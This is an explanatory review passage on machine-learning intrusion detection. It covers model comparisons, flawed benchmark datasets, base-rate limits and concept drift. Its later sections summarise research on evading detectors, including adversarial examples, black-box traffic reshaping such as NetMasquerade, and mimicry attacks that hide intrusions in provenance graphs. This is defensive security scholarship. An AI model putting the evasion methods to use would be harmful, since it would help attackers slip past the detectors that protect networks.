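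In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) trained four tree-based models and three neural networks on four public datasets. A tree-based model had the highest F1 on every dataset, by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over the best neural network, a Transformer adapted to tables. That lead is small compared with the effect of changing how researchers split the data, which, as seen earlier, can move a score by more than 40 points.

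The models also differed more in the share of attacks they found than in overall F1. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, a simple neural network had an F1 of 0.942 but found only 61% of attacks, while the Transformer found all of them with a false positive rate of 1.3%. On CICIDS2018, every model missed more than half of the attacks. Some of these gaps may come from the models' settings rather than their type. Bouke and colleagues list extra weight for the rarer class in three of the tree-based models and the Transformer, but not in the boosted-tree program XGBoost or the other two neural networks. Those three found only 21% to 25% of the attacks in CICIDS2018, compared with 38% for the Transformer and up to 44% for the other tree-based models.

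Saad and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on identical subsets of labelled data, repeating each test five times. The table gives the average macro-F1.

| Input | Labelled examples per attack type | Plain neural network | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flows | 50 | 0.595 | 0.679 | 0.574 |
| Flows | 1,000 | 0.762 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| Flows | 5,000 | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.825 |
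| Packets | 50 | 0.632 | 0.884 | 0.811 |
| Packets | 1,000 | 0.843 | 0.924 | 0.857 |
| Packets | 5,000 | 0.863 | 0.995 | 0.943 |

Random forests did clearly better than the neural network on packets, but the results on flows were close. The neural network was basic, so a more advanced design might do better. SPHBI, a detector that turns each packet header into an image, scored 0.992 on packets with 1,000 examples per type, well ahead of the random forest.

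Tuning models fairly is harder than giving them the same data, because neural networks have more settings and are more sensitive to them. Ideally, each model would get the same number of tuning trials on validation data. In *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026), a deep network reached 99.74% accuracy, slightly behind a random forest and XGBoost. Too little tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the network was tuned more carefully and trained longer than the tree models.

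Decision trees suit flow records because they split on thresholds, such as whether a flow lasted more than 300 seconds, so it doesn't matter if one feature runs to millions and another only to 1. Flow features also overlap a lot, and *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) argues that trees exploit this redundancy efficiently. Convolutional and recurrent networks are built to find local patterns or order in data, and a single row of summary statistics has little of either. A random forest is therefore a good first model to try for a flow detector. The case for deep networks is stronger where order or connections matter, as in event sequences and provenance graphs, although even there simple models such as Velox can do as well.

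### Neural networks that supply beliefs

Hybrid systems try to combine the strengths of both approaches. In evidence theory, for instance, someone must decide how strongly each observation supports each conclusion, but a hybrid system can use a neural network to learn this instead.

*Development of Network Security Based on the Neural Network PSD Algorithm* (Li, Ji and Jiang, 2022) uses an Elman network, an early recurrent design. A genetic algorithm chooses the network's starting weights by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. The network's output divides belief among two levels of safety, danger and "unknown". Before applying Dempster's rule, the system gives less weight to evidence that disagrees with the rest, to avoid absurd results like the certain backup.

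The hybrid of evidence theory and an Elman network has a reported accuracy of up to 80% on NSL-KDD, based on eight correct security levels out of ten samples. The summary table gives 70% for evidence theory alone and 60% for the Elman network alone. But if a "class VI" in the individual results is a misprint for IV on the five-class scale, each got seven right, and the hybrid was ahead by one sample.

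The dataset, NSL-KDD, is also a poor match for the method because it doesn't record open ports, equipment failures or the network's layout, which the security levels are supposed to reflect. The scale is flawed too. When danger is the most likely state, a belief in it above 0.55 gives class IV, while a lower belief gives the more serious class V.

In a better test of this idea, Saad and colleagues used evidence theory to combine a neural network that processes packets with one that processes flows. With 50 examples per attack type, their method had a macro-F1 of 0.827, compared with 0.782 for a purely neural combination. Both figures varied by about 0.065 between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. With 5,000 examples, both methods scored 0.970.

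### Neural networks combined with rules

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or logic. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 publications, in a version that covers work up to early 2026. In 22 of them, the neural and symbolic parts learn together or are closely interwoven. Another 55 connect separate parts, such as a language model that calls a formal verification tool, and the other 26 are ordinary systems included for comparison. The review finds that closer integration often goes with better performance, but it compares results from different tasks and tests, and some of its ratings are the reviewers' own judgments. It also describes standards for evaluation as still at an early stage.

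Some systems called deep neural networks learn very little. Popescu-Bodorin and Togher's network for scoring software projects is easy to explain because it is mostly a formula. Each of its 80 units has a named function, and the designers chose the main weights. For example, the programming language counts for 25% of the basic score, with C rated 10 for risk and Go rated 4.

*DeepWeave* learns from labelled traffic. Its software first searches this traffic for features that separate each attack from the rest and turns them into rules. A neural network trained on the same kind of traffic estimates the probability of each attack. A "coupling" then determines how much each part influences the result. In one version both parts must agree, in another either is enough, and in a third the rules are used only when the network is unsure.

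For example, in a SYN flood an attacker opens many connections to a server without completing them. One rule checks for a high rate of connection requests and many unfinished connections. If those conditions have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.88 and the neural network gives 0.9, the result is 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.74, because all three must hold. An analyst can see all three figures.

With 50 labelled flows per attack type, the best version of the neural network with rules had a macro-F1 of 0.849, compared with 0.595 for the same network without rules and 0.584 for the rules alone. With 5,000 flows per type, it scored 0.921, while boosted trees scored 0.825. On packets, it scored highest with 50 examples, but with 5,000 it scored 0.985, slightly below the random forest's 0.995.

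These comparisons are controlled in most respects, but not in the amount of data used, which matters most when labels are scarce. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the rules from a larger pool of past data, so *DeepWeave* benefited from far more than 50 examples, while the random forest did not. Performance also depends heavily on how the rules are combined with the network. With 50 flows per type, the version that uses rules only when the network is unsure scored 0.593, no better than the network alone.

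*DeepWeave* took about 278 microseconds to classify a flow, 12 times as long as boosted trees, but its explanations were more stable than SHAP's. When Saad and colleagues retrained it on five different samples, the deciding rule stayed the same in 96% of cases, whereas SHAP's top feature for the plain neural network stayed the same in only 19%. The rules were also short, averaging 2.4 conditions. The researchers haven't tested whether the rules help analysts make better decisions.

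Rules learned from data can pick up the same shortcuts as a neural network. But people can read the rules, so Saad and colleagues were able to review them and delete those that relied on known quirks of the datasets.

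## Do results on public datasets hold on working networks?

The quirks that Saad and colleagues deleted from their rules come from the way researchers staged and recorded the attacks. A neural network trained on the same recordings may rely on the same quirks, but nobody can find them by reading its weights. Ni tested on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, three public datasets that much of the field uses. High scores on these datasets are good evidence about working networks only if the traffic in them resembles what a company's detector would see.

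### How researchers made the datasets

NSL-KDD is the oldest of the three, and its attacks are more than 25 years old. Its records come from an attack simulation that DARPA sponsored in the late 1990s. They became the KDD Cup 99 dataset for a data-mining competition in 1999, and Tavallaee and colleagues released the cleaned version, NSL-KDD, in 2009.

A team at the University of New South Wales released UNSW-NB15, a dataset of about 2.5 million records, in 2015. It combines harmless traffic from a practice network with ready-made attacks of nine types, launched by a commercial hardware generator.

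For CICIDS2017, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built a small victim network and a separate attacker network. Software agents imitating real users produced the harmless traffic, and common attack tools and a few scripts produced the attack traffic. The institute's program, CICFlowMeter, converted the packets into 2.8 million flows. The team labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and victim's addresses during the hours of that attack.

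Researchers keep using staged data because companies rarely publish their traffic, which contains private information, and because it is hard to tell afterwards which real flows were attacks. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) gives both reasons, and counts 2,817 citations of UNSW-NB15 and 3,264 of the paper shared by CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. In principle, a popular dataset lets researchers compare a new model with hundreds of older ones. But among the CICIDS2017 papers compared in *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022), no two reported the same number of flows in each class, so they had not really run the same test.

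Making a new dataset doesn't necessarily make results more likely to hold on a working network. *Malicious traffic prediction model for ResNet based on Maple-IDS dataset* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.83% accuracy for a situational awareness model. The paper's own dataset has 2,588 records, 1,386 of them from flooding attacks, and the baseline is CICIDS2017.

### What the audits found

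Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced the flows in CICIDS2017 back to the original packets in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) and found an error in CICFlowMeter. A TCP connection closes only after both sides have signalled that they have finished sending. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first signal and recorded the few remaining packets as a new flow with the same label. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

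Labelling by address and time also meant that connections counted as attacks even when the attacker sent nothing. Of the 1,507 flows labelled as password guessing on a web page, only 151 remained after Engelen and colleagues rejoined the leftovers and set the empty connections aside. This casts doubt on the finding, described earlier, that Liu and Yao's classifier caught only 41% of 301 such flows. Since 301 is a fifth of 1,507, those flows were probably a test sample with the original labels, and most of the "attacks" the classifier missed may not have been attacks.

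The DoS Hulk attack tool didn't work either. It was meant to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, but this version instructed the server to close them. In all, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. A random forest's F1 for botnet traffic then rose from 0.60 to 0.99, but its overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the audit to the dataset's 2018 successor, and researchers can now use corrected data.

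Correcting a dataset's labels doesn't fix badly designed attacks. Flood and colleagues examined more than 65 types of attack in seven datasets and found design faults in all of them. In CICIDS2017, all the flooding attacks they checked request the same default web page. As a result, the server's reply is about 11,595 bytes long in 97% of those flows, a size that never occurs in the harmless traffic. LUCID, a convolutional detector with 100 inputs per flow, and a random forest that used only three features both had an F1 of 0.997 on these attacks. LUCID's extra complexity may help on more varied traffic, but testing that requires a different dataset.

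In UNSW-NB15, the "Generic" class is supposed to contain attacks on encryption methods, but it consists mostly of DNS records, the routine lookups that turn website names into addresses. The class makes up two-thirds of the dataset's attack records. Scoring models such as LSTM-DT give each attack type a fixed impact, so they score the harm of these records using a label that doesn't describe the traffic. Other datasets include attacks on closed ports, which could never have succeeded.

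Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 papers, most from leading conferences, that used these datasets. In all but a few, they found no evidence that the researchers had examined the raw traffic.

### Shortcuts and near-copies

Training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the attack. In the CICIDS2017 botnet traffic, the attacker's server rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines. A rejected connection ends with a reset packet, and Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest trained on this data had learned to treat resets as a sign of botnet traffic. On a working network, the same model might flag computers that are trying to reach a server that is switched off, and miss a botnet whose server accepts connections.

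After the correction, the *absence* of resets became an important clue. The near-perfect F1 of 0.99 may therefore depend partly on a new shortcut.

UNSW-NB15 has a shortcut that affects nearly every attack type. Each packet carries a "time to live" counter, which limits how many routers the packet can pass through and starts at a value that depends on the operating system. The attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received harmless traffic. Flood and colleagues separated attacks from harmless flows with 98% accuracy using only this counter and the protocol.

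A random split hides these shortcuts, as it did for encrypted traffic, and it also puts copies of the same record in both the training and test sets. Engelen and colleagues' corrected version of CICIDS2017 has about 159,000 port-scan flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from corrected data, which left only 7,695 port-scan flows. If a record has five identical copies and 70% of all records go into the training set, a copy in the test set has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.3⁴) of having at least one twin in the training set, so a model can label it correctly from memory.

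Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, compared random splits with splits that put each attack campaign entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Where the data didn't identify campaigns, Campos kept whole days together instead. On the original CICIDS2017, the best F1 for separating attacks from harmless traffic was 0.997 with a random split and 0.596 with whole campaigns held out.

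The split explains only part of the drop. In the stricter test, Campos also limited the depth of the trees and discarded some harmless training data, and some held-out campaigns used attack tools that were absent from the training data. Errors in the dataset also contributed, since the same strict test gave 0.949 on a corrected version. That result is much more encouraging, but port scans and the infiltration flows grouped with them make up nearly half of the attack flows in the corrected version, and the model still performed poorly on rare web attacks.

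Strict splits also can't remove a shortcut present throughout a dataset. On UNSW-NB15, Campos's random forest still had a balanced accuracy (average recall across classes) of 99.3% for detecting attack flows, but 38.2% for identifying the type of attack.

### What happens when attacks are rare

Even without shortcuts, most alerts can be false when attacks are rare, as earlier examples showed. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this point, known as the base-rate fallacy, to intrusion detection in 2000. If a share *b* of all flows is malicious,

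precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

Ni reports a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 3%. If these rates held for each flow on a network where 100 of every 1,000,000 flows are malicious, the detector would find 95 of the 100. It would also flag 3% of the other 999,900, which is 29,997 false alarms. Precision would be 95 ÷ 30,092, or about 0.3%.

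Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would still be about 0.3% if the detector found all 100 malicious flows. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500, more than 300 times lower than Ni's. For this reason, Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detection system more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

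Published improvements are often small by this standard. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports that a deep network reduced the false positive rate to 2.0%, from about 5.5% with a random forest. On the paper's example network of 50,000 flows an hour, false alerts would fall from about 2,750 an hour to 1,000, which is still one every 3.6 seconds.

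However, analysts don't have to see every flagged flow. Software can merge 500 flows from one backup into a single alert, and a detector has 20 chances to catch an attack made up of 20 flows. Running a second detector on the flagged flows also helps. If it had Ni's error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, the 30,092 flagged flows would be reduced to about 90 attacks and 900 false alarms, for a precision of 9%. In practice, the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a flow that one detector scores as unusual often gets a similar score from another.

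### Training on one network and testing on another

A company that buys a trained detector needs it to work on a network that wasn't in its training data. Campos tested this with CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, which have the same features and similar attacks but different network layouts. The models only had to separate attacks from harmless flows.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
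|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 |

New attack campaigns, rather than the change of network, seem to cause much of this loss. When Campos trained and tested on the same network, using only the 2018 data and holding out whole campaigns, the best F1 was 0.767, about the same as the 0.776 for a random forest trained on the 2017 data.

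Flood and colleagues found that a feature can identify an attack in one dataset but fail in another. A random forest that used only the initial window size (how much data a computer offers to accept at the start of a connection) identified DoS Hulk traffic almost perfectly in the 2018 dataset. In CICIDS2017, which includes the same attack, a forest trained on that feature identified no Hulk flows.

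Other datasets show the same problem. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was the best model when trained and tested on the same dataset, either UNSW-NB15 or ToN-IoT, but did much worse when trained on one and tested on the other. The two datasets share only seven features, so the models also had less information. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites drops in macro-F1 of up to 30 percentage points when models trained on one dataset from industrial devices are tested on another.

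Detectors do sometimes work on networks they were not trained on. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) tested detectors on attacks recorded on other networks. The detectors missed most of these attacks, but one trained on ToN-IoT recognised botnet attacks with an F1 of 82%, although its training data contained none. Another, trained on flooding attacks, worked well on floods produced by different means. Floods look much alike on every network, so a company can put more trust in a flood detector trained elsewhere than in a web-attack detector trained elsewhere.

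### Testing on later traffic

Networks also change while a detector is in use. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, familiar behaviour becomes more or less common, as when more employees start making video calls. In concept drift, the behaviour itself changes. For example, a new backup program might send large files out of the network every night, when previously such transfers would have indicated data theft.

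Staged datasets cover a few days or weeks, so they can't show much drift. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) instead uses real traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, sampled in January 2011, 2016 and 2021. It tests models on the 2021 traffic and measures the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A random forest scored 0.90 when trained on 2021 data and 0.61 when trained on 2011 data. A deep network combining convolution with an LSTM fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79.

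This is a point in favour of deep networks, which usually do no better than trees on flow data from a single period. But the result comes from one set of recordings with unusual labels. Nobody knows which flows were attacks, so a program labelled them by combining the alarms of four older anomaly detectors. Part of the drop may have occurred because those detectors behaved differently on newer traffic. The published scores also imply that more than half of the flows in each sample were labelled anomalous, a far higher share than on a company's network.

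Tiresias showed that drift isn't always so damaging. How long a detector lasts depends partly on its features. Michel and colleagues scored each feature by how much its statistics change from one period to the next and how far they have moved from their starting point. The second measure catches slow changes that look harmless at each step. They then trained detectors on the most stable features. Many of these describe who connects to whom, which stays stable because a scan has to contact many machines whatever tool the attacker uses. By the last test period, their measure of retained performance was 0.60 for detectors using these features and 0.38 for those using ordinary flow features.

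### Retraining and the cost of labels

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, either on a schedule or when a drift detector raises an alarm. Some detectors check whether accuracy has fallen, which requires correct labels for recent traffic. Others compare the statistics of recent traffic with those of the training data. They need no labels, but they may raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a new video service that doubles the average flow size.

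*CADE*, a well-known system from 2021, flags individual records that don't resemble any class in the training data. It appeared to recognise unfamiliar attacks very well in the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017. Flood and colleagues found that the test had included each flow's timestamp, which was a strong clue because the attacks took place in short periods. Without timestamps, the F1 for infiltration fell from 0.9999 to 0.0537. On corrected data without timestamps, *CADE* scored above 0.99 on infiltration and DoS Hulk but zero on password guessing, so the method can work, though the original test couldn't have shown when.

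According to *AI for DevSecOps* (2024), *OWAD* looks for shifts in the whole distribution of normal activity, explains them and adapts the anomaly detector.

A supervised detector needs new labels each time it is retrained. If an analyst takes one minute to check a flow, 10,000 flows take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. At the base rate used above, a random sample of that size would contain one malicious flow on average. Active learning reduces the work by having analysts label only the records likely to improve the model most, such as those it classifies with the least confidence. Anomaly detectors avoid most of this work, but somebody still has to check the new traffic for intruders.

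Adding data doesn't always improve results. When Schraven and colleagues combined the samples from all three years, their deep network did worse than when they left one year out. Campos also warns that frequent retraining achieves little if the new data is as narrow as the old.

### Sommer and Paxson's objections

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson anticipated many of these problems in 2010. They asked why machine learning had succeeded in product recommendations and spam filtering, while hardly anyone used it to detect anomalies on working networks. They argued that intrusion detection is a different kind of task.

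Machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector is meant to find activity that wasn't in its training data. This relies on the assumption that the training data covers everything normal, which is never true of a real network. Deep learning hasn't solved this problem.

Errors also do more harm in cybersecurity than in other fields. A wrong book recommendation does little harm, whereas every false alarm takes an analyst's time and one missed attack can be a disaster. Ranking alerts reduces the time lost to false alarms, but it doesn't solve the base-rate problem.

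Sommer and Paxson described a "semantic gap" between finding that something is unusual and explaining what it means for the organisation. Of their objections, this one has since been addressed best, through provenance graphs and language-model agents, but still only partly.

Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that traffic varies enormously, even within one network over a short time, and the tests across networks and years support this. They complained about the lack of good public data, and *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019) repeated the complaint nine years later. Corrected labels now partly address this problem, but they mostly cover staged attacks. The last difficulty Sommer and Paxson raised, that attackers adapt to the detector, barely arises in a fixed recording.

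Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, later looked for ten such problems in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, with two reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least three. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that wouldn't be available in practice. Testing only in a laboratory, using unsuitable performance measures and not properly considering attacks on the model itself each affected more than half.

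Another pitfall is evaluating a neural network without comparing it to a simple method. Arp and colleagues made this comparison for *Kitsune*, the detector made of small autoencoders, on a recording of the Mirai botnet infecting household devices. Their simple method used only the number of packets in each ten-second window. It took the range that holds the middle half of the normal counts, extended it by 1.5 times its width in both directions, and flagged anything outside. If the middle half lies between 100 and 140 packets, for example, the limits are 40 and 200. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this rule found 99.6% of the attack packets, while *Kitsune* found 88.2%. The recording was therefore too easy to justify a neural network. Arp and colleagues don't suggest using the rule on a real network, where an infection would be far less conspicuous.

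Researchers can avoid several of these pitfalls by working more carefully, and some now do. Campos's strict splits address leakage, and comparing Velox with more complex graph-based detectors provided the simple baseline that earlier studies lacked. Unrepresentative data and laboratory-only testing are harder to fix because researchers need access to working networks. In a survey by Arp and colleagues, 92% of the responding authors agreed that laboratory-only tests were common in security papers.

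### Results from working networks

Tests closer to real conditions have given mixed results. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) set each detector's threshold on separate validation data, as a security team would have to. On two of its datasets, no detector reached a setting that would be practical to use. One was a large recording from an organisation's internet gateway, to which earlier researchers had added scripted attacks.

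*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) reports a more successful case, in which a company ran its detectors on tens of thousands of production machines. The detectors search the operating systems' audit logs for specific attack techniques, such as the reverse shell, in which a compromised machine opens a connection to the attacker and accepts commands through it. After several stages of filtering, the reverse shell detector produced an average of 0.48 tickets a day for human investigation.

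The company also compared a model that keeps learning from newly labelled alerts with one that stays fixed. The learning model alone raised 10 true alerts and 9 false ones, while the fixed model alone raised no true alerts and 86 false ones. These numbers are small and don't include attacks that both models missed. But a precision of about 53% on live data is more useful to a security team than 99% on CICIDS2017, because it reflects the real base rate of attacks and the company's unusual but harmless activity.

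The detector's narrow scope probably helped. Sommer and Paxson had recommended looking for a particular kind of attack instead of anything unusual, because designers can then work out in advance which features should reveal it and which harmless programs behave similarly. But a company then needs a separate detector for each technique, and none of them will detect an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies files in the ordinary way.

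## Can an attacker escape detection by changing its behaviour?

An intruder with a stolen password may go unnoticed without trying to hide. Other attackers change an attack so that a trained model classifies it as harmless, which researchers call evasion. Evasion targets a detector already in use, whereas poisoning corrupts the data used to train it.

### How a small change can alter the output

An attacker with a copy of a network can use the calculation from training to find which inputs affect the output most, then change those inputs while keeping the weights fixed. If a small change makes the network's answer wrong, the altered input is called an adversarial example.

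*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gave an early demonstration with a tiny network trained to output 1 only when both of its inputs round to 1. With inputs of 1 and 0.37, the network correctly gave a low output, 0.11. Raising the second input to 0.43, which also rounds to 0, raised the output to 0.95, because the network had learned a steep step at that point. Where either input is close to 0, the output is almost flat and a similar change has very little effect, so an attacker looks for inputs where a small change alters the output sharply.

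The same idea worked on a larger network that read handwritten digits. Papernot and colleagues made it mistake a digit for another of their choice in 97.1% of attempts, by changing an average of 4% of the image's 784 pixels, or about 32. People still read the digits correctly. Each altered image took less than a second to make, but the attack required the network's weights.

### Why traffic is harder to change than a picture

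The features of a network flow all come from the same packets, so an attacker can't change each one independently, as it could the pixels of a picture. Padding packets to raise their average size, for example, also raises the total bytes and the bytes per second. A picture with altered pixels is still a picture, but altered packets must follow the rules of the protocol or the receiving computer will discard them. The attack must also still work. An intruder can spread the theft of customer records over a week, but the records still have to leave the network.

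Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish changes to a row of features from changes to the real object behind it. Calculating a row that would fool the detector is fairly easy, but there may be no real traffic that produces it. They set four conditions for a realistic attack:

- The attacker is able to make the changes.
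- The altered attack still does its job.
- The changes survive any cleaning of the data before the model sees it.
- The result looks plausible to a person who inspects it.

Unwanted changes that come with a wanted one are called "side-effect features". In the padding example, the extra bytes per second are a side-effect feature.

Suppose a flow has 5,000 bytes, including 1,200 that were resent because packets got lost. An evasion program lowers the total to 1,000 to make the flow look normal but doesn't change the 1,200. The altered flow is impossible because its resent bytes exceed its total. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) excludes such flows, along with those that have negative values, fractions of a packet or a changed protocol. But a flow consisting of a single 5,000-byte packet would pass these checks, even though most networks limit packets to about 1,500 bytes.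 The paper states that its rules don't guarantee that an attacker could produce the flow.

Many published evasion rates come from altering rows of a dataset, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) explains that such rates are systematically too high. Realistic evasion is still possible. Pierazzi and colleagues built working Android apps that evaded a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app. But attackers have less control over network traffic than over an app they wrote, because half of a network conversation comes from another computer.

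### What attackers know and what they can change

Researchers usually classify attackers by what they know about the detector.

| Attacker | Knowledge |
|---|---|
| White-box | The model and its weights |
| Grey-box | Part of the design or similar training data, often enough to build a substitute model |
| Black-box | Only the detector's reactions, such as whether it blocks a connection |
| Blind | Nothing about the detector |

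Partial knowledge of a detector may not help an attacker much. Longari et al. (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested intrusion detectors for the networks inside cars. Attackers who knew the exact model did far better than those who had only its training data, whose results were closer to those of attackers who knew nothing.

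Which features an attacker can change matters just as much. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of a flow into three groups. Attackers directly control what they send, including the destination port, the packet sizes and the TCP flags (markers that open or close a connection). They control average timing and speed only indirectly, through sustained behaviour, because these also depend on the other computer's timing. They can't set the number of bytes the server sends back. Li counts 14 directly controlled features in the CICIDS2018 dataset. Changing only directly controlled features fooled detectors built on language models more than 60% of the time on several datasets.

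### Evasion experiments on traffic detectors

*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) tested three detectors on a Raspberry Pi. The detectors caught 91.1% to 99.8% of ordinary port scans. A program that learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, then varied the scans.

| Detector | What the attacker could see | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Black-box | 92.9% |
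| XGBoost | Grey-box | 61.9% |
| Convolutional network | White-box | 98.1% |

The XGBoost result is odd because extra information made the attacker less successful. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) treats a white-box test as an upper limit on a model's weakness, since a fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can. That holds for an ideal attacker, but a real attack program may use its information badly. A detector that withstands one well-informed program may still fail against another with less information. The grey-box rate also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across three runs. Evasion rates also don't measure whether the altered scan still found any open ports.

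In the strongest result, the attacker knows nothing about the detector except whether traffic gets through. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes NetMasquerade, which learns what normal traffic looks like from public recordings and adjusts the sizes and timing of an attack's packets to resemble it. Its training also penalised changes that would stop the attack from working. NetMasquerade evaded six detectors in 80 scenarios, with a success rate above 96.65%. It was also efficient, needing no more than ten steps of changes and able to produce about 4,200 altered packets a second.

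These results assume that the detector blocks traffic automatically, so the attacker can see which traffic was detected. They also assume that it classifies traffic by patterns such as size and delay, without reading the content. If the detector only sends alerts to analysts, the attacker doesn't get this feedback. The security team may also notice the attacker's test traffic.

Other attacks don't need trials. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* summarises one by Tan and colleagues that adjusts a flow while it is in progress and evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time. However, it must first train on traffic like the victim's, which an outsider may not have.

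### Hiding an attack in a provenance graph

Provenance-based detectors look for attacks in a record of what programs did on a computer. Changing packets doesn't affect this record, but an intruder who controls a process can make it do ordinary things as well as harmful ones. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) tested this mimicry on five such detectors by surrounding unchanged attacks with normal activity. All five detected the original attacks but missed every disguised version.

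The table gives the cost for three of the detectors. The detection rates and the first cost column come from a set of 100 attacks through a web browser, and the last column comes from a DARPA recording.

| Detector | Detected before | Detected after | Events added, browser attacks | Events added, DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 100% | 0% | 300,000, later 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 100% | 0% | 40,000 | 80,000 |
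| ProvDetector | 100% | 0% | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A normal browser recording has about 295,000 events and an attack recording about 28,000, so even the disguise that added the most events only made the attack about as large as normal activity. In the DARPA data, the added events came to less than 2% of a normal recording. Evading StreamSpot took far fewer added events once the researchers chose them to match the normal mix.

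StreamSpot and Unicorn are vulnerable because they summarise the whole graph, so a few harmful events among many ordinary ones barely change the summary. Averaging hides attacks in a situation score in the same way. ProvDetector examines only a few unusual paths, so an attacker can crowd out the harmful paths with unusual but harmless ones.

Goyal and colleagues also tested attackers with less knowledge. When the researchers changed a key setting in each detector without telling the attacker, the same disguises still worked at least 86% of the time. In a live test on virtual machines, an attacker who could read the victim's logs evaded all three detectors. An attacker who had to guess what normal activity looked like evaded two and partly evaded ProvDetector. These attacks relied on understanding how the detector summarised the graph, whereas a general-purpose program for generating adversarial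 examples ran for seven days without evading StreamSpot once.

Newer detectors judge individual nodes or events, which should make this disguise less effective. Velox, for example, predicts each event from the two nodes involved, so ordinary activity elsewhere can't lower the prediction error for a harmful event. An attacker would have to change the event itself, perhaps by using a program or file name that looks normal.

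Tests published in 2026 are encouraging but not very demanding. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) repeated the mimicry attack on its own detector and reports that performance fell modestly and the real attack remained visible. The test added 1,000 to 5,000 events, fewer than Goyal and colleagues needed against any detector in the table. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection on the 2018 CADETS recording under the attack software that Goyal and colleagues released. That software targets the older detectors, so the result is little evidence of how ProvAgent would perform against an attacker who studies it. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban have already begun working on ways to evade the newer detectors that judge individual nodes.

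Attackers can also evade written detection rules. *SoK* (2026), a review of detection on individual computers, reports that many public rules fail after small changes to a command. It distinguishes mimicry, which leaves the records accurate, from deleting or falsifying the records.

### Do the defences work?

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year, and got around seven with attacks designed against them. Those seven had made it harder to find the small input changes that greatly alter a classifier's output, but the classifiers were still vulnerable to such changes. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training.

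Adversarial training adds altered attacks, correctly labelled, to the training data. It doesn't guarantee protection against kinds of alteration that weren't in that data. For network traffic, the altered examples should also correspond to packets that someone could send. Jin and Apostolaki's *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* presents a method for generating such examples. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered traffic, because the model learns to classify everything close to an attack as an attack, including harmless flows.

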